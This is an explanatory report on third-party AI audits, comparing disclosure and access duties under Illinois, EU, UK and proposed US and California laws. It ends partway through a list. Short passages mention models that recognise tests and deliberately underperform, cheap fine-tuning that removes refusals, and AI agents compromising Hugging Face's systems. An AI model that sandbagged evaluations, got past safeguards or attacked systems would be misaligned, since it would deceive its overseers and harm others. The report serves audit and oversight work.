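# Disclosure Duties and Internal Oversight in Third-Party AI Audits

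## Third-party AI audits: the parties, the terms and the laws

In a third-party AI audit, a body independent of an AI company checks the company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The practice borrows from older fields, such as financial auditing and consumer product safety testing, where outsiders depend on facts that only the company can see. Customers, insurers and governments depend on AI companies in the same way. For example, when a company states that its newest model is safe to release, almost all the evidence that could confirm or refute the statement is on the company's own servers.

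So far most outside scrutiny of AI companies has been voluntary and fairly shallow. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most third-party assessments rest on public information and publicly available products. Where developers open up more, they usually do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. (Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in the field growing, though their picture of its present state does not flatter it.)

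Illinois was the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the Illinois Act) on July 6, 2026, and the audit requirement applies from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as the significant step beyond earlier laws in California and New York.

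### The parts of an audit

Suppose a developer (a company that trains or supplies an AI model) states that it tested a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. If an outside body audits that statement, the developer is the auditee. A deployer, which uses the model in its own business or service, can also be an auditee. Most of the people who will rely on the auditor's report, such as customers, investors, insurers and regulators, will never see the evidence.

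The criteria are the rules or standards the auditor uses to judge the auditee. If the developer's frontier AI framework (its published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk) promises tests before every release, it is the obvious criterion here. Evidence is anything that helps show whether the developer kept that promise, such as test logs, records of which model version the testers used, the date of the release decision, and staff interviews. The conclusion is the auditor's reported judgment on whether the developer met the criteria.

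An audit's criteria can cover only part of a law. The Illinois General Assembly limited the Illinois audit to section 10 of the Act, which covers the framework, the transparency report that accompanies each new model, and related duties. The duty to report safety incidents to the state is in section 15, so an auditor would examine incidents only indirectly, through the developer's own written procedures for handling them. Law firms tend to describe the audit more broadly, as a check of compliance with the whole Act, as in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

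Section 10 also lets the developer decide what to promise on most of the ten topics that a framework must address. A developer that promises little can then easily pass an audit. Brundage and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately empty claim, "we thought about safety before deploying this system," which an auditor could verify without anyone learning much. They want auditors to apply outside standards and informal best practices as well as the company's own commitments. The Illinois Act partly meets this goal by requiring the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards.

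### Evaluations, certificates and inspections

An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do. The dangerous-capability test in the running example is an evaluation, and the auditor's job is to find out whether it took place as described and met the criteria. Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers act as attackers and try to get past a model's safeguards. An auditor may use either to gather evidence, but an outside laboratory may also do either without conducting an audit.

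Usage varies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups evaluating, auditing and verifying together as third-party assessment. Brundage and colleagues also treat an audit as one kind of assessment, and they apply "evaluation" to organizations as well as models. But the difference between an audit and an evaluation has legal consequences. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins classify this as a self-described policy commitment, not an audit mandate. A developer could commission excellent outside tests of a model's biological knowledge without anyone ever checking whether the developer followed its own framework.

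Certification ends in a mark or certificate confirming that a product or management system meets a standard. The mark of Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organization, appears on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Certification normally involves a test or an audit, but the buyer sees only that the product or system passed. An audit report can give a mixed result. The Illinois version, for example, must describe and explain any material deviations.

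Unlike third-party auditors, government inspectors are officials who can usually compel access. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. They did so with the companies' cooperation, so their work is closer to evaluation than to inspection.

A company that checks itself performs a first-party review, such as when a developer's safety team rereads its own test logs. A customer or business partner that checks its supplier performs a second-party review, such as when a bank's staff read those logs before buying access to the developer's model. The bank is outside the developer but has a stake in the deal, and it owes the public no report.

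### Assertions, materiality and assurance

"We tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release" is a management assertion, a statement by the auditee's management that the auditor either tests or has to rely on. It packs several claims into one sentence:

- The tests took place.
- They finished before the release decision.
- The version that the testers used is the version that customers got.
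- The tests covered the dangers that the framework names.
- The results in the report are all the results.

An auditor can check some of these directly by comparing dates or rerunning a sample of the tests. The last one is much harder to check because it amounts to a claim that nothing else exists. Auditors commonly collect signed statements from management on such points, called written representations. These establish who made the claim but are weak evidence that it is true.

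Information is material if it could change the audit's conclusion or a reader's decision, so some errors in an assertion are immaterial. For example, logging a Wednesday test as Tuesday would not change anyone's decision if the release came a month later. Leaving out that engineers continued training the model after the tests may well be a material error, because the tests were then run on an earlier version than the one in use.

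Financial auditors often express materiality as a number, such as a percentage of profit, but there is no accepted equivalent for dangerous capabilities. The Illinois Act requires auditors to report "material deviations" and bars developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but its list of definitions does not include "material." Auditors could plausibly look to the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A lapse that bears on harm of that size seems material even if it is procedurally minor. This is an inference from the statute, and the first auditors will have to make the judgment themselves, probably over some objections from their clients.

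The assurance level is how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given the access and work behind it. Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor mainly asks questions and looks for inconsistencies, then reports having found nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, which is a high level but not a guarantee, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the claim is right in all material respects.

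In the example, a limited-assurance auditor might interview the testing team, read its report and query the model from outside. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also repeat some of the tests, confirm that the released model is the one that was tested, and trace the release decision through internal records.

Brundage and colleagues extend this into four AI Assurance Levels. The first corresponds to limited assurance and takes a few weeks to a few months. The second corresponds to reasonable assurance and takes months or longer. The third is a multiyear engagement, and the fourth is continuous verification that would catch a company actively trying to deceive. They recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

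By their account, audits at the lower two levels can find mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. An auditor working today has a fair chance of noticing that a developer accidentally tested the wrong version, but a much lower chance of noticing that it hid a bad result. The Illinois Act does not set an assurance level. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and describe their methods, and readers will have to judge from that description how far to trust the conclusion.

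### Who holds the evidence and who pays

The basic difficulty is that the auditee holds nearly all the evidence and largely chooses what to show. The developer in the example knows every test it ran, on every version, and which results prompted an argument, while the auditor knows only what the developer has volunteered or provided on request. Brundage and colleagues note that when an assessment involves non-public information, developers can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether it is published.

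An auditee can exploit this without lying. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A developer could submit its flagship model, with flawless test records, while a riskier internal variant went untested. The auditor's finding would be correct about the flagship, but it would be a mistake to read it as a finding about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness" and note that it can also happen by accident, because auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to see.

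The auditee also usually picks the auditor and pays for the audit. Under the Illinois Act, the developer hires the auditor but may not make payment depend on the results, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other. These rules prohibit the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't remove the auditor's incentive to keep the developer as a client.

The usual reply is that auditors depend on their reputations. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed as a result. But the example supports the opposite view at least as well, because Arthur Andersen approved the accounts despite having an enormous reputation to lose.

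### The rules and their dates

These are the rules that matter most for AI audits, roughly in order of effective date, with their status in early December 2026.

- New York City Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers and employment agencies to use automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year.
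- The EU Digital Services Act (DSA) has since 2023 required yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The EU AI Act, which applies in stages from February 2025, requires documentation from developers of general-purpose models and will require providers of "high-risk" systems to show that those systems conform to its rules.
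- The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for such models.
- California SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and does not require an audit.
- Virginia HB 797, enacted in 2026, directs a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation.
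- California SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, set up standards for AI auditors and a state register of them.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with duties close to those of SB 53 and likewise no audit.
- The Illinois Act also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out.
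- The federal FRONTIER Act is a proposal and binds nobody.

Only Local Law 144, the DSA and the Illinois Act contain a general mandate for outside audits, and the two already in force, Local Law 144 and the DSA, do not target frontier developers. The audit under Local Law 144, a New York City law, mostly compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so it is closer to an evaluation than an audit. The DSA covers platforms whether or not they use AI. Before 2028, therefore, none of the listed laws will require a developer to have an outside auditor review how it handles catastrophic risk.

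LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the Illinois bill passed by wide margins, 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The law firm Cooley reads the result as the start of a shift from disclosure to verification. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The two positions are partly compatible, since published commitments give auditors something to check.

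California is regulating auditors of frontier developers before it requires any such developer to hire one. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on the state's register may conduct a "covered AI audit," which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that a separate Californian regime would add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing.

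The AI Act's dates have moved. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Cooley lists the old and new deadlines:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, e.g. for hiring, education or credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI safety components in regulated products, e.g. medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
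| Systems for use by public authorities | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2030 |

CV-sorting software, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as an example of high-risk AI, falls in the first row. The rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. Even once the rules apply, providers of most stand-alone systems will assess their own conformity, without an outside body.

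The amendment did not change the duties for general-purpose models. They have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Code of Practice helps developers meet these duties, but following it does not give them a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonized standard would.

Illinois, California and New York use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and under the Illinois Act later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A large frontier developer is a company with such a model whose corporate group had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. In Illinois, a smaller company with a frontier model must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it does not need a framework or an auditor. A company that passes the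 revenue threshold after the audit duty has begun has 90 days before the duty applies to it. The EU's computing threshold is lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and attaches extra duties to it.

Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by performance, as any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. A developer with a more efficient training method could meet that definition with a model that ranks near the top of every benchmark but took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If the developer had no larger model, the Illinois audit duty would not apply to it.

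## The duty to disclose: granting access, answering and volunteering

A law can require three things of an auditee: opening its records on request, answering questions truthfully, and volunteering information the auditor did not know to ask for. Most audit laws contain some duty to open records, and several add a duty to answer questions. A general duty to volunteer information is rare, although without one, outsiders have difficulty learning much of what they most need to know about an AI developer.

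### How true answers can mislead

Suppose a developer promises in its frontier AI framework to test each new model on laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model completes at least half of them. The safety team runs the test before release, and the model completes 31%. A month earlier, a contractor for the research team had run the same tasks on an almost identical version with better prompts and software tools, and that version completed 58%. The contractor's log is stored in a research folder under a project code name.

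The auditor asks for the records of every test under the framework, and the developer hands them all over. The auditor then asks whether the model reached the threshold in any of those tests, and the developer says no. So the auditor reports that the developer tested the model as promised and that the model scored well below the threshold. The records are genuine and the answer is true, but readers will believe that the model can't do something, even though the developer's own contractor got a near-copy of the model to do it.

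A better question might have exposed the problem, such as whether anyone had ever got a higher score from this model or a closely related one. But an auditor can't think of every such question, and the person answering may never have heard of the contractor. The safety team in this example could have met its duties to open records and answer questions in good faith, without hiding anything.

### The Illinois access clause

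Section 10(d)(1) of the Illinois Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary to comply with the third party's obligations," including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The same clause lets the developer impose security protocols, such as limits on copying and note-taking.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 19, has the same access clause, word for word, as the version the Senate passed two days later. LegiScan lists no House amendment after that, so the enacted clause should be identical. The amendment isn't a safe substitute for the rest of the Act, though. For example, it contained a passage on companies that modify another developer's model, which the Senate's final version does not include.

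The auditor's right to unredacted documents covers only those a large frontier developer must publish: its framework, a transparency report for each new model, and a redacted copy of each audit report. The transparency report need only summarize the developer's risk assessments, so even the unredacted version may not include the test logs behind them. To see those logs, the auditor has to show that they are reasonably necessary. The auditor has to show the same for incident reports, which developers send to the state but don't publish.

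"Materials" is also a limited word. It plainly covers documents and data, and probably test results stored in a database. It is less clear whether it covers an interview with the head of the safety team or a session with the model itself.

The Act does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. The word "reasonably" suggests an objective test, so neither the developer's opinion nor the auditor's should settle the matter, and a court could in principle rule on it. But under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and auditors have no right of action under the Act. Refusing access is also not on the list of violations that carry a penalty, so the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without the necessary material isn't the audit the Act requires. That argument seems decent, but nobody has tried it.

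In practice, the developer will decide first what is necessary, because it has the files. The clause measures necessity against the auditor's obligations, so the auditor's best reply is to point to them. The Act requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework. An auditor could hardly do that without records of cases where management overruled the safety team's objection to a release. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which normally require enough evidence to support the conclusion. If the developer still refuses, the auditor must describe in its report the nature of the information it reviewed, so a careful reader might notice what is missing.

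The Act does not expressly require a developer to answer the auditor's questions. It does ban materially false or misleading statements, including those about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it should cover what a developer tells its auditor. But a developer that declines to answer has made no statement for the ban to cover.

The Act also contains no general duty to volunteer information, but the ban on misleading statements in section 10, which the audit covers, may come close to creating one by accident. In the example, the developer's transparency report would give the 31% result and leave out the contractor's 58%, because the Act requires summaries only of assessments under the framework. If the omission makes the report materially misleading, the developer has broken section 10, and the contractor's log is material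 to the audit. A cautious developer would therefore hand over the log, though a less cautious one could rely on the exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, especially if nobody on the safety team knew about the log.

Developers must volunteer some information to the state. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred, and large developers must regularly send summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. None of this goes to the auditor automatically. An auditor that didn't ask could finish its work without learning of an incident that the state had known about for months.

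### European rules on platforms, high-risk systems and general-purpose models

Article 37(2) of the DSA is more explicit. It requires very large platforms and search engines to give their auditors the cooperation and assistance needed for an effective and timely audit, including access to all relevant data and premises and answers to oral or written questions. They must also not hamper or unduly influence the audit. A platform that gave its auditor access to its premises but told staff not to answer questions would breach this duty. In Illinois, the auditor would first have to argue that the word "materials" covers answers from staff.

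Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which sets out how DSA audits work, adds a limited duty to volunteer information. Before the auditor starts its procedures, the platform must send it a description of the internal controls for each obligation under audit, along with information on who makes the relevant decisions and how the relevant algorithmic systems work. This helps a great deal with planning, because an auditor that knows which controls and systems exist can ask much better questions. It is less useful for finding individual bad results. Under an equivalent rule for AI developers, the developer in the example would have had to tell the auditor that its research team ran its own experiments, but the auditor would still have had to ask about them.

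The EU AI Act has its own access rules, in Annex VII, for notified bodies, which are the organizations that governments authorize to check high-risk systems. Among stand-alone systems, their role is mainly limited to biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied harmonized standards. For those, the notified body's access grows in steps:

- The provider submits technical documentation with its application, including test logs and all test reports, dated and signed.
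- Where relevant and necessary, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
- If the evidence is inadequate, it can require more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it.
- It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, once all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

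The last step makes the notified body justify its request, whereas the DSA simply requires platforms to hand over what is relevant. Annex VII is fairly strong on volunteering, however, because providers must supply "all" test reports before anyone has asked a question. They must also report planned changes that could affect compliance, and declare that they have not lodged the same application with another notified body. The declaration is aimed at providers who would apply to several bodies and use the most lenient. Whether "all test reports" would include an informal experiment by a contractor is debatable, and Annex VII does not apply to general-purpose models as such.

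For the most capable of those models, the safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice commits developers to use independent external evaluators. There are exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Developers are supposed to give evaluators suitable access to the model, and information such as its specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.

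Past results are the most useful item here, because someone about to test a model for biological risk would want to know that an earlier tester got 58%. But "as appropriate" leaves the first decision to the developer, though the EU's AI Office can question it later. The Code also gives outside evaluators only some of what they need to find out what a model can do, and it doesn't create an audit of whether the developer kept its promises.

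### What British directors must state to their auditors

British company law has the most complete disclosure duties of the laws compared here, though it was written for financial accounts. Section 499 of the Companies Act 2006 gives an auditor a right of access at all times to the company's books, accounts and vouchers. The auditor can also require information and explanations from any officer or employee, and from certain others, including people who have since left. An AI auditor with the same power could question a safety researcher who resigned midway through the year under review.

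Section 499 also settles the question that Illinois leaves open, by letting the auditor demand whatever information and explanations "he thinks necessary" for the audit. A company that objects has to argue that the auditor doesn't honestly think the information is necessary, which is much harder than arguing that the request is unreasonable. The main limit is legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers.

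Section 418 deals with what the auditor doesn't know to ask for. The annual directors' report must state, for each person who is a director when the board approves it, that:

- so far as the director is aware, there is no relevant audit information of which the auditor is unaware; and
- the director has taken all the steps that a director ought to take to become aware of such information and to make sure that the auditor has it.

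Relevant audit information is information the auditor needs in connection with preparing its report. The steps include making enquiries of fellow directors and the auditor, and doing whatever else reasonable care, skill and diligence require. A director who knows the statement is false, or is reckless about whether it is, commits an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to stop the board approving the report.

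This is formally a duty to make a statement, but in effect it is a duty to volunteer information, because a director who knows something relevant can't honestly agree to the statement until someone has told the auditor. The requirement to take steps matters just as much, because without it a director would be safest learning as little as possible.

In the example, section 418 would work well if a director had heard about the 58% result, but less well if only the contractor and a research manager knew. The directors' statement about what they were aware of would then be true, and the remaining question would be whether a careful director would have asked the research team about tests outside the framework. The answer should probably be yes at a company whose main public promise concerns dangerous capabilities.

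The statement offers limited protection against fraud. It was already compulsory when the British café chain Patisserie Valerie collapsed in January 2019, after years of false accounts. People willing to falsify records will also sign a false declaration, and their honest colleagues can disclose only what they know. The duty is more useful against neglect and the temptation to stay quiet about an awkward result that nobody has asked about.

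### The FRONTIER Act

The access terms in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are closely related to those in Illinois. The bill would require large frontier developers to have an annual outside audit of their compliance with their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed "independent verification organization."

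For the annual audit, the bill repeats much of the Illinois clause but expands the list of what the auditor can access to "materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" to its work. Access would have to be timely. The longer list removes most of the doubt about whether access includes interviews and live systems, but the bill does not settle who decides what is necessary. The audit would also be narrower than the Illinois one, covering only whether the developer complied with its framework. A developer could therefore argue that a test outside the framework, such as the contractor's, was irrelevant.

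Licensed verifiers would have a stronger claim to the contractor's log, because they would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, and a result of 58% with better tools bears directly on that. But the developer would have to grant access "upon request," so a verifier that hadn't heard of the log would have no clear right to receive it. The verifier's report would have to describe any material limitation on scope, access or information, but that too helps only with limitations the verifier knows about.

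The bill makes the verifier, not the developer, vouch for the completeness of the assessment, although the developer is far better placed to do so. The verifier's lead partner must certify that the assessment report omits no material information. The developer faces a penalty for a material omission in its follow-up report, which sets out the verifier's key findings and opinion, but not for failing to mention something during the assessment. The bill's ban on knowingly conveying a false impression covers only the developer's transparency report, so it is narrower here than the Illinois ban.

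The FRONTIER Act has not progressed far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on July 23, 2026, the day it was introduced. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They developed it as part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A discussion draft of that proposal would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Even without an override, a federal access clause could replace the Illinois one, because the Illinois Act lets developers comply through a federal law that the state has designated, if that law's incident reporting and audit requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter.

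### California's ASSURE Act

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, which would strengthen California's SB 53. It would apply its strictest rules to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) gives three provisions that bear on disclosure:

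- The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large frontier developers.
- Frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- California's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to disclose information relevant to an incident.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the bill. In *RTFB* (2026), he summarizes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, actual enforcement and a lower computing threshold of 10^25 operations.

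State assignment would change the relationship more than any access clause could, because the developer would no longer choose who examines it. Embedded evaluators would also depend less on formal requests, and might hear about the contractor's experiment in conversation. But people can work at a company for years without learning what another team is doing, so embedding doesn't fully replace a duty to volunteer information. How much the bill adds will depend largely on what developers must show these evaluators, which the published summary doesn't cover.

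The incident rules impose a true duty to volunteer information, but the duty is owed to the government and follows an actual failure. Bauer-Kahan's office notes that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold, including the attack in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of what the public knows about such incidents therefore comes from companies that chose to report them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes the lawyer Goli Mahdavi, who called the scale and sophistication of the Hugging Face incident "shocking even by AI safety-research standards." Since an incident-reporting law may not cover an event like that, auditors can't safely assume that a general access clause would bring less visible problems to their attention.

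### The argument for a duty to volunteer

The case for adding such a duty to AI audit laws can be set out as follows:

1. An audit's conclusion can mislead when material information is missing, even if everything the auditor saw was genuine.
2. Auditors can request only what they know about or have some reason to suspect.
3. Frontier developers hold a lot of material information that outsiders have no reason to suspect.
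4. Someone at the company usually knows about it, or could find it more cheaply than the auditor could.
5. Duties to open records and answer questions do not oblige that person to come forward.
6. So a law that invites the public to rely on audits should oblige the company to volunteer material information.

The example above shows that a conclusion can mislead in this way, but the claim about what auditors can request is slightly too strong. Auditors can make sweeping requests, such as for every evaluation of every version of a model, or ask to search the company's systems themselves. The case for a duty to volunteer is much weaker where a developer keeps a central register of its tests and grants wide search rights. But sweeping requests yield only what the company has recorded and labelled recognizably, and many developers would resist them on security grounds.

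Few deep audits have taken place, so there is little direct evidence of how much material information remains hidden from auditors, but there is a structural reason to expect a lot. Financial auditors know roughly what records a company must have, and many transactions leave a trace with someone else, such as a bank or a supplier. A developer's internal experiment may leave no trace outside the company, and no convention dictates which experiments a developer should run. California learned of serious incidents mainly through voluntary reports, which also suggests that much stays hidden, though incidents are more conspicuous than unwelcome test results.

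It is also fair to assume that the company can find information more easily than the auditor can, but knowledge in a large developer is scattered. The person who knows a relevant fact may be a contractor who has since left. A duty that applies only to what directors already know would miss a lot of information, so the law also needs to require them to ask.

The final step is to judge whether the duty's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, since a duty can improve audits and still not be worth having. Three objections are relevant to this judgment.

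### Vagueness, over-disclosure and legal exposure

A duty to volunteer "material" or "relevant" information may be too vague to obey, especially without an agreed numerical threshold. Two honest engineers could disagree about whether an experiment with unusual prompts qualifies. If the penalty is serious, the company will want to know in advance what it must disclose.

British directors have lived with a similar standard for about two decades, and it ties relevance to what the auditor needs for its report, which is fairly definite. The Illinois Act already uses "material" for deviations and misleading statements, so developers there have to judge what is material anyway. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty further by listing what developers must always hand over, as the EU does for platforms and high-risk systems. A list for frontier developers might include every test for the dangers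 named in the framework that was run on a released model or a close variant, every exception to the framework, and every incident report sent to a government. A general duty would then cover only what the list missed. This reply seems mostly successful, though there would be some unpleasant arguments in the first few years about what counts as a close variant.

A developer may also disclose too much. If it fears punishment for omissions, it may send the auditor everything, and the contractor's log would be as hard to find among two million files as it was in the research folder. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case on what companies must tell shareholders, the US Supreme Court warned that too low a threshold for materiality could bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information."

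An auditor can handle large volumes of documents better than a shareholder can, particularly now that AI can search them. More importantly, the British duty concerns what the auditor is aware of, and a company doesn't make its auditor aware of a fact by burying it in an archive. An AI law could make this explicit by requiring management to provide a short written list of the matters it thinks could change the auditor's conclusion, with the supporting records attached. Management would probably still pad the list to protect itself, but a padded list of 60 items is a much smaller problem than a missing log.

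Legal exposure is the most serious objection. An injured person's lawyers may later obtain a test result that the company volunteered. In the United States, showing an outside auditor confidential legal advice generally waives attorney-client privilege for that advice. Material prepared for litigation has a separate protection, and a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Deloitte* (2010) that giving such material to an auditor does not necessarily waive it. Staff who know that the auditor will see every bad result may write less down or decide not to run an experiment at all. Both the company and the auditor would then know less about the company's models.

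The law can reduce some of this exposure. Section 499 preserves privilege and bars prosecutors from using a person's compelled answers against them, except in a prosecution for lying to the auditor. Illinois exempts audit working papers held by the state from public-records requests, and its Act creates no new right for private parties to sue. But the Act leaves other laws in place, so someone harmed by a model could still sue for negligence and demand the same papers. Lawmakers could also limit the use of volunteered material in private lawsuits, though that would take evidence away from the people with the strongest claim to it.

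The worry about discouraging experiments is harder to answer. A framework can require particular tests, and a duty to make enquiries takes away some of the advantage of not knowing, but neither makes a researcher try a new attack that nobody has required. Some of this chilling effect already exists, since lawyers can obtain internal records in litigation whether or not the auditor has seen them. The duty to volunteer adds slightly to this exposure, but it also gives a developer some protection, because a company that promptly gave a result to its auditor is difficult to accuse of concealing it.

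The case for the duty seems good overall, at least for large frontier developers, who can afford the enquiries. The British form is the best starting point, but directors of an AI company are unlikely to know about individual experiments, so the people who run research, safety testing and security should each sign a similar statement for their own areas. The FRONTIER Act would be the easiest text to amend, because it already requires the verifier to certify that nothing material is missing, and the developer could certify the same thing first.

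### The laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Open records | Answer questions | Volunteer information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | All materials reasonably necessary to the audit | No express duty, but a ban on materially misleading statements | No general duty to the auditor; incidents go to the state |
| DSA and Delegated Regulation 2024/436 | All relevant data and premises | Yes, oral or written | Listed items before the audit begins |
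| EU AI Act, Annex VII | Documentation and data; the model itself only as a last resort | Further evidence on demand | Listed documents and planned changes |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary; covers evaluators, not auditors) | Suitable access to the model and information | No express duty | Past evaluation results, as appropriate |
| UK Companies Act 2006 | Books, accounts and vouchers at all times | Yes, whatever the auditor thinks necessary | Yes in effect, through the directors' statement |
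| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (proposed) | Materials, records and systems reasonably necessary | Access to personnel | No general duty to the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers (proposed) | The same, on request | Access to personnel, on request | No general duty during the assessment |
| ASSURE Act (proposed) | State-assigned evaluators inside the company | State orders to disclose information about incidents | Incidents, to the state within 24 hours |

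## How much access an audit needs and how secrets are protected

Most access laws entitle an auditor to whatever is necessary or relevant, and leave the parties to work out what that is. The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. An auditor can check a developer's claim that its model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent by prompting the model. But if the developer claims that its safety committee saw the test results before approving the release, the auditor needs the committee's minutes rather than access to the model.

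### Kinds of access

Each row of this table pairs a kind of access with a claim that an auditor can't properly check without it.

| Kind of access | A claim that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Model outputs | The released model refuses to help with nerve agents. |
| Internal states and weights | The model failed a dangerous-capability test because it lacked the ability, and did not recognize the test and hold back. |
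| Fine-tuning | A thief could not cheaply retrain the model to drop its refusals. |
| Training data and history | The developer removed detailed virology papers from the training data. |
| Safeguards | The filters around the model block 99% of dangerous requests. |
| Internal deployments | The models that staff use run under the same monitoring as the public product. |
| Security records | Nobody has copied the weights without permission. |
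| Minutes | The safety committee saw the test results before it approved the release. |
| Staff interviews | Safety researchers can object to a release without harming their careers. |

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and internal states are the values the model computes with them as it processes an input. Internal states sometimes contain signs that a model has recognized a test, even when its answers don't show it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so at least one leading developer takes the possibility seriously. Methods for reading internal states are still imperfect, so an auditor should treat the results as evidence rather than proof.

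Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse, often without removing its dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can undo the refusals. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used it to remove most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat models for less than $200. An auditor who can neither fine-tune a model nor test a version without safeguards may give a low score to a model that refused tasks it could have done.

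Most developers also add filters around the model to block dangerous requests or answers. A user who gets no answer can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the exchange, so an auditor needs to test the two separately. Otherwise the developer might relax a filter after the audit without realizing that only the filter had been preventing dangerous answers.

Minutes and interviews work best together. Minutes show what a committee decided and which documents it had, but they often leave out objections. A researcher can describe these to the auditor, preferably without a manager in the room, and the auditor can compare the account with messages sent at the time.

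For access to the model itself, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use three levels that Jacob Charnock and colleagues had proposed:

- With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers, and has only basic documentation.
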